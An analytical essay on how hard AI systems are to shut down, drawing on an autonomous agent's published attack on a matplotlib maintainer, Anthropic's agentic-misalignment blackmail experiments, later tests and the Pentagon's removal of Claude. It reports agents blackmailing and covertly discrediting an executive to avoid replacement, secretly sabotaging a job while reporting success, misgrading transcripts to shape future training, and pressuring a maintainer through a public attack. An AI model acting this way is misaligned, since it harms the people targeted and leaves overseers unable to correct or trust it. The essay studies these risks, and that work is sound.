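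The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and the file contained none.

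Nobody knows who wrote all of the agent's personality file. OpenClaw agents can edit these files themselves, and the operator could not say when the line about standing down had appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes like a human's, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several combative lines, the agent added to them, and the operator monitored the result only loosely. So even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator probably made one more likely.

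The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and their statement did not explain why. Shambaugh takes the delay as a sign that they may not have regretted the attack. But he thinks it most likely that they had not planned it and were too interested in the public reaction to stop the agent. Turning off a program of this kind takes minutes, and the operator would have lost almost nothing except the experiment, which had just become much more exciting. If Shambaugh is right, the publicity gave the operator a reason to keep the agent running, though there is no sign that the agent wrote the article for that purpose.

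Outside observers were more doubtful that the agent had acted on its own. Willison (2026) wrote on the day Shambaugh's post appeared that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that a person could just as easily prompt one to do it. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found a template for blog posts on the agent's site, with blanks for the day's insight, and inferred that somebody had told the agent to blog in this style. The operator later confirmed telling it to blog. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) objects that AI safety researchers depend on finding evidence of machine autonomy, because dull findings bring neither funding nor headlines.

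That last objection is a reason to read such claims carefully, but it does little to discredit an activity record that anyone can download. It also doesn't apply well to Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who put the chance that a human directed or impersonated the AI at one in four. His 75% estimate that the AI acted on its own is a reasonable guess. There is strong evidence that an AI wrote the article, but the evidence that nobody asked for it comes largely from the person with the most reason to say so.

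Whether the operator ordered the article or the agent acted alone matters for preventing the next attack. If the operator ordered it, the agent was a tool, and the remedy is to hold the operator responsible. If the agent acted alone, it was trying to make itself harder to refuse, and better supervision or a milder personality file might have prevented that. Both remedies depend on being able to find the operator, which is why Shambaugh wants rules that tie agents to the people who run them. He argues that the distinction matters little to the rest of us, because a tool that makes harassment easy and an agent that attacks people unprompted are both bad, and he is right as far as the target is concerned.

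### What the attack achieved

The code stayed out of matplotlib. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

The attack also didn't persuade Matplotlib's maintainers to relax their rule. An early version of the project's *Contributing guide* only told people to be wary of posting AI output and to make sure they understood any code AI had helped them write. By 23 February the guide strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Golin (2026) quoted that wording when he asked the developers of another open-source project, NuttX, to vote on adopting it. In a later version, Matplotlib also warns that it will close AI-generated changes submitted for tasks reserved for beginners.

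Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the time he wrote about the operator's statement, the account had stopped posting. One of the agent's last posts, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", described its configuration. Shambaugh does not report that the agent campaigned against the shutdown, although it had earlier published an article over a rejected code change.

Few people other than the operator could have stopped the agent. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If one company had noticed and cut it off, the agent could have continued on another company's model. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, which would have ended its work there but left the program running. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record.

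### Why the gatekeepers held out

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model used invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs, and that this was the most serious case. AISI found no resulting harm. It cautions that these were a few events in an unusual test, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and that some runs had faulty instructions. It is also unsure how far the model believed the situation was fictional. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI could establish this with more confidence than Shambaugh could, because it had set the task itself.

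A clear rule helped Shambaugh most directly, because it let him close the request without judging the code or the agent's character. Another maintainer backed him up in the discussion. The article attacked him personally, although the policy belonged to the whole project. Other projects can easily copy such a rule. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars agents from the organisation's projects and gives maintainers a standard reply to paste in, so nervous volunteers don't have to write their own refusals.

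Public support was less dependable, since Shambaugh had to work for it. He wrote his reply the same day, hoping to reach readers before the agent's version spread. He calls himself "uniquely well-prepared" for the attack. He already used AI coding tools and knew what OpenClaw agents could do, so he never feared that the article came from an obsessive stranger who might turn up at his door. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers, which collect and sell them, and frozen his credit reports. He told Weiss that he had "totally got lucky", partly because the agent openly identified itself as an AI agent.

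Many gatekeepers would be more vulnerable than Shambaugh. A student who moderates a forum may have no audience for a reply, and may not realise that a machine wrote the attack. Someone with a real secret would have more to lose than Shambaugh, whose attacker had only his coding history to use against him. He expects that a similar attack would already work "against the right person", and that the next thousand targets will not be ready. These are predictions, and neither case involved a gatekeeper who gave in. Obscurity may offer some protection, since an article about an unknown moderator might find no readers, whereas Shambaugh drew a large audience to the attack by publicising it. But an employer who searches for the moderator's name could still find the article years later.

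The law would have been little help to Shambaugh. When Weiss interviewed him, he no longer thought the article was libellous, although he had called it defamatory in February. He said that its false statements had done him little damage, and that some of the damaging statements were true but would have been shameful only if he had turned away a person rather than an AI agent. Even with a good case, he would have needed court orders against GitHub and then probably an email provider just to learn whom to sue.

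Invented identities also threaten public support because they can imitate it. If five invented users ask for a change, a maintainer may think they are real. The maintainer in AISI's test refused anyway, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Human review also takes time, which volunteers are already short of, and a tired reviewer with a long queue is easier to wear down. Shambaugh told Weiss that matplotlib now receives at least several times as many poor contributions as before.

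### What carries over to shutdown

MJ Rathbun was trying to get its code accepted, and the model in AISI's test was trying to complete an exercise. Neither was trying to avoid being switched off. But an official who recommends cancelling an AI contract could face the same kind of article, and might weigh the risk to their reputation and career against a benefit that goes mostly to other people. An employer can reduce that pressure as matplotlib did, by deciding under a published rule and in the organisation's name.

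Shutting down an AI system would be harder in one respect than refusing MJ Rathbun's code was for Shambaugh. Nobody needed the code, so refusing it disrupted nothing. But people depend on a system already in use, and they would be more receptive to an article attacking the official who wants to shut it down.

On the other hand, someone who can switch an agent off can respond to an attack by doing so, which Shambaugh could not. An attack on that person can therefore backfire, like the freight agent's letters to customers. MJ Rathbun's article failed to get its code accepted and led Shambaugh to ask for the agent to be shut down. The agent could attack Shambaugh's reputation because he worked under his own name. Because its operator was anonymous, his request took days to reach the right person, and critics who wanted the agent stopped did not know whom to complain to.

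## Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Nobody outside the project knows exactly what MJ Rathbun's operator told it to do. Researchers can avoid that problem by inventing a situation and writing every instruction in it, as Anthropic did in 2025 to test whether AI agents would act against a company that planned to replace them. Models from five developers usually threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic's newer models no longer do this in the same test, but they are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested.

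### The scene and the rates

The researchers, who included Aengus Lynch and Benjamin Wright, called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". Wright told VentureBeat that the term means an AI system acting against its company's interests, either to preserve itself or to do what it thinks it should. The researchers gave each of 16 models the role of an email agent at an invented company, where it could read the company's email and send messages without approval.

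The agent learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon. In the main version of the experiment, the company also no longer shared the goal in the agent's instructions, such as serving American interests. Nobody told the agent to threaten Johnson. Claude Opus 4, acting as the agent, wrote to him that his wife and the board would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities" unless he cancelled the wipe, in which case the affair would stay secret.

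| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, in an adapted scene |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, in an adapted scene |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, in an adapted scene |

The three low rates come from *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. It suggests that o3 and o4-mini may have done better because OpenAI's reasoning models consider the company's safety rules before they answer.

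Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought the similar behaviour of different companies' models pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's quirk. The first five rates support this view. But the rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1% to 80%, so a developer's choices probably matter a great deal, although the adapted scenarios make the comparison rough.

Some models described their own actions as wrong in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta called its plan "risky and unethical", then went ahead because it seemed the most effective way to force a delay.

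### Replacement and conflicting goals

In the main scenario, the agent had two possible motives for blackmail, because the wipe would both end its operation and stop it from pursuing its goal. The researchers tested these motives separately. In one version, the replacement was a newer, better model with the same goal, and models still blackmailed Johnson. Some wrote that "self-preservation is critical", while others doubted that the replacement shared their goal.

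The researchers used a different scenario to test a conflict of goals without any threat to replace the agent. As LawAI describes it, an agent with a mission such as promoting American industrial competitiveness worked for a company that had turned away from that mission. An apparent competitor then emailed to ask for confidential plans. VentureBeat reports that all 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs.

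Either motive was therefore enough to produce harmful behaviour. The version in which the replacement shares the model's goal is more useful for judging whether a model is trying to deter its own shutdown, because the most obvious thing left for blackmail to prevent is the wipe itself. Hannah Fry's test of Cass could not separate motives in this way.

In another, deliberately extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger in a server room and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Most models cancelled it at least some of the time, and the highest rate was 94%.

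When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Wright called the remaining cases a failure of training and pointed out that the experiment left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second program checking what the agent sends. Such a check would probably have caught most of these emails, because they were not subtle.

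### Pleas before threats

Anthropic had described an earlier version of the scene in May 2025, in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. In that version, the person with the secret was the engineer responsible for replacing the model. Anthropic found that the model blackmailed him in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values, and did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

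But Claude Opus 4 and its predecessors strongly preferred to argue for their survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the main decision-makers. Anthropic had to design the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept replacement. The 84% is the blackmail rate when those ethical options were unavailable.

Pleas may be more relevant to ordinary companies than blackmail. A plea is also an attempt to make the agent harder to replace, because a manager who reads one may feel cruel or expect colleagues to object. Unlike a threat, it gives the manager little reason to think the agent is dangerous. If the staff already depend on the agent or like it, a well-written plea gives them arguments for keeping it. Forbidding all pleas would be a poor remedy, because some planned replacements are mistakes and companies might want to hear the agent's objections.

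Anthropic did not consider the blackmail a major new risk. The behaviour was hard to provoke, the model reasoned about it openly, and it did not seem to affect ordinary work.

### How the threat works on the decision

The threat meant that Johnson might lose his marriage if he went ahead with the replacement, while most of the benefit would go to his employer. The replacement would cost the company no more than before, so Johnson's interests now conflicted with the company's. The freight company's managers had a similar conflict of interest.

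The experiment measured models' attempts to deter their replacement, but Johnson is fictional, so it could not show whether blackmail would have worked on a real executive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about the scenario. The reasoning mentions that the chief executive had approved the wipe, so Johnson would have had to explain why he cancelled it. He could also have shown the email to his colleagues, which would have given them a much better reason to switch the agent off. The model, which had received further training, declined to blackmail him and wrote that an AI system willing to do so is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down".

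In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 chose a method that Johnson would have found harder to trace. It posed as an automated security system and emailed his wife, claiming that company policy required it to report misconduct. Unlike a threat, the message demanded nothing and could have distracted or discredited Johnson, who was in charge of the wipe, without alerting him to the agent's resistance.

### Chimpanzees, actors and contrived scenes

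In July 2025 twelve researchers at AISI, the British institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers valued such anecdotes without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted his signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

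Summerfield and colleagues think that people who write scenes for AI models can prompt them much as one would prompt an improvising actor. They object that the blackmail scene ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a less contrived situation. They also object to describing models as "willing" to cause harm, since a good actor can improvise as a gangster who kneecaps his rivals and nobody takes this as a guide to how the actor behaves at home. They do not rule out AI scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

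Some of Summerfield and colleagues' general complaints do not fit the blackmail study well. Anthropic's researchers counted how often each model resorted to blackmail, so the study was more than a collection of anecdotes. The models also weren't just following instructions, which is how Summerfield and colleagues explain some other results. When the researchers told the agent not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed Johnson in 37% of runs.

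The complaint that the scenario was contrived is stronger. Changing the agent's motive kept the secret, the deadline and the shortage of alternatives, and a secret affair is a familiar setup for blackmail in thrillers. Anthropic acknowledged when it published the study that it had deliberately limited the models' choices. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the risk. A scenario written for that purpose can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a bad way to estimate how common the behaviour is.

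Anthropic's main reply is that a model should not blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scene. The blogger Zvi agrees in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, and thinks the main problem with unrealistic tests is that an AI might notice they are unrealistic and play along. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an actor's threats harm no one, while an agent that mistakes a real company for a fictional one can email threats to real people.

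*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action. Researchers could then compare invented scenes with the instructions that businesses write. The scene in the system card, for example, included an instruction for the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. A business might write something similar for a sales agent without thinking about the agent's survival.

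The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use when the study came out, and Lynch told VentureBeat that limits on what AI systems were allowed to do would mostly prevent it. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cited the article attacking Scott Shambaugh as a real-world warning sign.

### The training that lowered the rates

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trace the blackmail largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had an email account and faced a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and played the AI as fiction often portrays it. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene was not named Claude.

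The researchers tried different kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 to see which would reduce misbehaviour. They then averaged the model's rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenes | 15% |
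| Similar examples in which the AI also gives its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many examples with reasons | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of the right action did little unless they also included good reasons for it. The advice chats were the most efficient, as 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of them matched the result of 85 million tokens of scenes like the test. In these chats the user, not the model, faced the dilemma, so the model was not simply learning to pass the test. The result also depended on the quality of the replies, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have. Without that rewriting the rate was 19%.

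In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The result supports the idea that the model had learned from fiction how an AI in trouble behaves.

Anthropic has since reported, in a passage skybrian excerpts in *Teaching Claude why*, that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has avoided blackmail completely in this test. For Haiku 4.5 itself, this is weak evidence of good character, because Anthropic trained that model and Sonnet 4.5 on scenes much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

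An unreleased early version of Sonnet 4.5 still blackmailed in 22% of runs, according to IT Brief Australia. Anthropic's researchers raised that rate by strengthening a pattern of internal activity they associated with desperation, and lowered it by strengthening one they associated with calm. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposes monitoring such patterns as an early warning, which might catch an agent before it sends a blackmail email.

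Training a model's character has worked less well elsewhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, on three short constitutions. Two of the resulting models took harmful actions in the agentic misalignment test somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Each constitution had five rules, including preferences for America and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the training had worked. The experiment suggests that other developers cannot assume they will get the same benefit as Anthropic, but it does not refute Anthropic's result, because these constitutions were quite unlike Claude's.

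In the same experiment, Khursheed and colleagues gave the models further training that rewarded them for breaking their rules by answering harmful requests written as maths problems. The models with character training learned to do this more slowly than the original model, but nearly as thoroughly. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their methods to protect a model whose training rewards bad behaviour.

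### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In the 2025 study, the researchers had Claude judge whether the scene was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test.

These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign it at random. Something else in a run, such as how seriously the model took the scenario, may have affected both its belief and its behaviour. But suppose the belief was the only cause. A model that believed 10% of the runs were tests would blackmail in 0.9 × 55.1% + 0.1 × 6.5%, or about 50%, of runs. A later model with the same inclinations that believed 90% of the runs were tests would blackmail in about 11%. The measured rate would fall by more than three quarters, although the later model would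 be just as likely to blackmail when it thought the situation was real.

On these figures, getting better at recognizing tests could not by itself bring the blackmail rate below 6.5%. Later Claude models had a rate of zero, which suggests that training also helped, unless those models are also more careful during tests than Claude was in 2025.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is not enough to measure how often it recognises one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for putting a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers applied the method to runs in which Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test. The descriptions included "This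 feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

In another test, which gave Claude chances to do damage while writing code, 16% of the descriptions showed signs of suspicion, although Claude never expressed any. The figure was 26% for problems from a standard programming test and below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. The last figure suggests that the method does not find suspicion everywhere. But the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that were not in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

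So the zero blackmail rates are good evidence that newer Claude models will not blackmail anyone in this test scenario, but weaker evidence about what they would do to a real engineer with a real secret. Newer models may also have read about the scenario, which is now famous. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the 2025 study.

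A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets because it had convinced itself they were simulated. A model that mistook a real executive for a fictional character might threaten him more readily.

### Other failures in the models of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, though they acknowledge that it might still have suspected a test.

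In one scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind, whose team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected on the grounds of the model's welfare, and the project lead had restricted its right to post messages. The agent reasoned that if it cancelled the removal job, people would notice and restart it. Instead, it gave the job a file full of zeros, so that the run finished normally without removing anything, and reported success.

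Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, although most sometimes stopped or changed the job and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by testing it on particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 runs, more than any other model. It hid its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so its suspicion made little visible difference.

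An agent that blackmails the person in charge reveals that it is resisting. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead let the project lead believe that her order had taken effect, so it didn't need to give her a reason to withdraw it. When she asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether anyone had changed anything, the agent admitted what it had done, which suggests that teams should routinely ask their agents such questions.

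A second experiment has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Models graded transcripts in which another model refused an order, so the correct grade was always "non-compliant". When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Mythos Preview that this grade would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong grade 85.6% of the time. When they reversed the stated consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, the rate was 16.7%. Other companies' models were much less affected, but the refusals concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Developers increasingly use AI graders to decide what a model should learn and which behaviour needs a person's attention, so a grader like this could influence those decisions without threatening or persuading anyone.

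Blackmail also still occurs in the tests. In another scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Switching off the agent would not have ended the threat, because the user would still have had the file.

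## Claude in the US government: the cost of removing a system in use

Anthropic's blackmail experiment involved a fictional company's plan to replace an AI agent. In 2026 the US Department of Defense actually replaced Anthropic's Claude models. The removal took a little over seven months, and the military was using Claude in a war for much of that time. Nobody has reported that Claude did anything to prevent its removal. The process was slow mainly because people had built other things on top of Claude, and many of them did not want to give it up.

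### The dispute and the court rulings

According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon was pressing four AI developers early in 2026 to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) summarises a BBC report on each side's reasons. Anthropic thought that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without human approval, and that mass surveillance could violate civil rights. The Pentagon thought that the law and the military, not a private company, should settle such questions.

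The Pentagon was also worried about losing access to Claude, which the contractor Palantir hosted on the military's secure networks. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying its leaders suddenly saw that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

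After talks failed, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider and wrote that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026).

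Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as its appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). The company won in California, where the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim". Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August struck down the order to federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

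The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined in April to suspend the other designation during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

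Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Anthropic used its legal rights energetically, but they did more to protect the company's other business than Claude's use by the military.

### Where the military used Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describing Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarized large amounts of raw information and had no connection to weapons.

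Claude's work was still important. Reuters reporting in Air Force Times (2026) describes staff using Claude to search large datasets and write code. Maven, a Palantir platform that supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CBS News obtained a memo on removing Claude and reported that the removal would affect systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

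### A deadline that moved

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, turned Hegseth's announcement into formal orders. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced how the deadline slipped:

| Date of the order | Who gave it | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth, in a public post | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies, in a memo | 2 September |
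| 2 April | Davies, in a nearly identical memo | 29 September |

The second memo left out a phrase that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, possibly because Lin had temporarily blocked one of the two designations a week earlier.

Some of the delay was ordinary paperwork, because each level of the hierarchy wrote its own instructions. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue an order less than a page long. Its research laboratory told contractors on 9 July to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

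Davies's March memo, described in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), also let units apply to keep Claude for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". They had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only Davies could approve it. It is unclear whether she approved any applications. But by allowing exemptions, she conceded that removing Claude from some jobs might be more dangerous than leaving it there.

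In the meantime the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (reprinted in Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The BBC's sources also said that Claude had been in use until the start of that month, including in operations against Iran. This fits Michael's account if the last users were outside Maven, though Michael had good reason to make the move sound nearly finished.

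### What removal cost

There is no published total for the cost of removing Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that replacing the models was "a substantial cost" and a loss of productivity. Palantir's Maven contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, but that is their full value, and only part of the software needed rebuilding.

Estimates of how long removal would take ranged from minutes to 18 months because they covered different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Before the ban, sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to need at least three months to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. Saunders thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.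 The Pentagon finished in about seven months, so either it hurried the certification or his estimate applied only to the hardest cases.

Much of the burden of removing Claude was the time it took people. One official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift data. Kahn warned that just after the switch, people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

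Contractors also had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies buy components from one another, so a firm may not know that a program it uses sends queries to an Anthropic model. Breaking Defense wrote that taking an inventory alone could be complicated.

Some people deliberately delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Waiting also made practical sense, because a court might have reversed the ban, and an office that had already removed Claude would then have paid both to remove it and to reinstall it. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

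Accounts differ on how good the replacements were. A contractor told Reuters in March that Claude was the best and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Neither source is neutral, and the models had changed in the six months between their statements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build agents. Their absence would have held back any model.

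### Who raised the cost

Claude did not try to make itself costly to remove. As far as anyone has reported, it summarised documents both before and after the order.

People at Anthropic made Claude harder to remove. Michael said the company had become "deeply embedded" because it sent engineers to work alongside its customers more aggressively than its rivals did. Anthropic then went to court, but it also acted to reduce the disruption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon and said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools in the middle of major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

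Rival models did the most to make Claude easier to remove. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. xAI joined it on those networks, and by the end of August both companies' chatbots were also available on the Pentagon's general AI portal, beside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's leaders didn't think Claude was irreplaceable, whereas people who loved GPT-4o, including some who relied on it for work, often believed that nothing could replace it.

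### Two readings of the removal

One reading is that dependence on Claude did a lot to protect it from removal. The president and the defence secretary both wanted to remove it, and they command the people who were using it. It still remained in use for more than a month after the original deadline, and the military relied on it in combat after declaring its maker a security risk. A decision-maker with less authority, such as a hospital manager, might have given up trying to remove it.

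The other reading is that the government ordered Claude's removal and got it during a war, even though users complained and contractors warned of long delays. Users also had no obvious reason to want Claude gone. If it had been inventing targets, many of the people who stalled would presumably have helped to remove it.

The second reading is stronger for a single supplier's model, provided that other companies sell a substitute. It has much less bearing on whether the Pentagon could manage without AI, because most of Claude's work seems to have passed to other companies' models and only some of it to people using spreadsheets. Switching suppliers is enough if the problem lies with one company, but it would not fix a fault common to all the leading models. Such a fault is a real possibility, since models from five developers usually resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

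Seven months is also a long time to keep running a system that has become dangerous. The Pentagon could accept a gradual handover because its dispute was over Anthropic's terms. It has not had to show that it could stop using a model within a week.

### The supplier's influence as a risk

The government argued that Anthropic's control over Claude was a danger. Michael feared that a safeguard might make the model refuse mid-operation. He also imagined a rogue developer who might "poison the model", for example by training it to make things up. In Fortune (2026), the Pentagon objected to any supplier that would "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in operations.

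The appeals court sided with the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk. Thayer makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He thinks Lin, the California judge, gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

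The technical premise is sound, because a developer can change a model's behaviour through training and customers can't identify the change by inspecting the model's weights. Anthropic's researchers used further training to make a model much less prone to blackmail, and a developer with bad intentions could presumably make one more prone to it. The Pentagon could test every new version before installing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently once installed.

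The argument is weaker as a reason to exclude only Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and xAI have the same power over their models. OpenAI also added limits on surveillance to its own agreement after a public backlash. The premise better supports having several suppliers, which Michael also wanted. "I need redundancy," he said. Six more months of wartime use would have been an odd response to a pressing fear of sabotage, though the Pentagon could reasonably answer that losing Claude overnight would have been worse.

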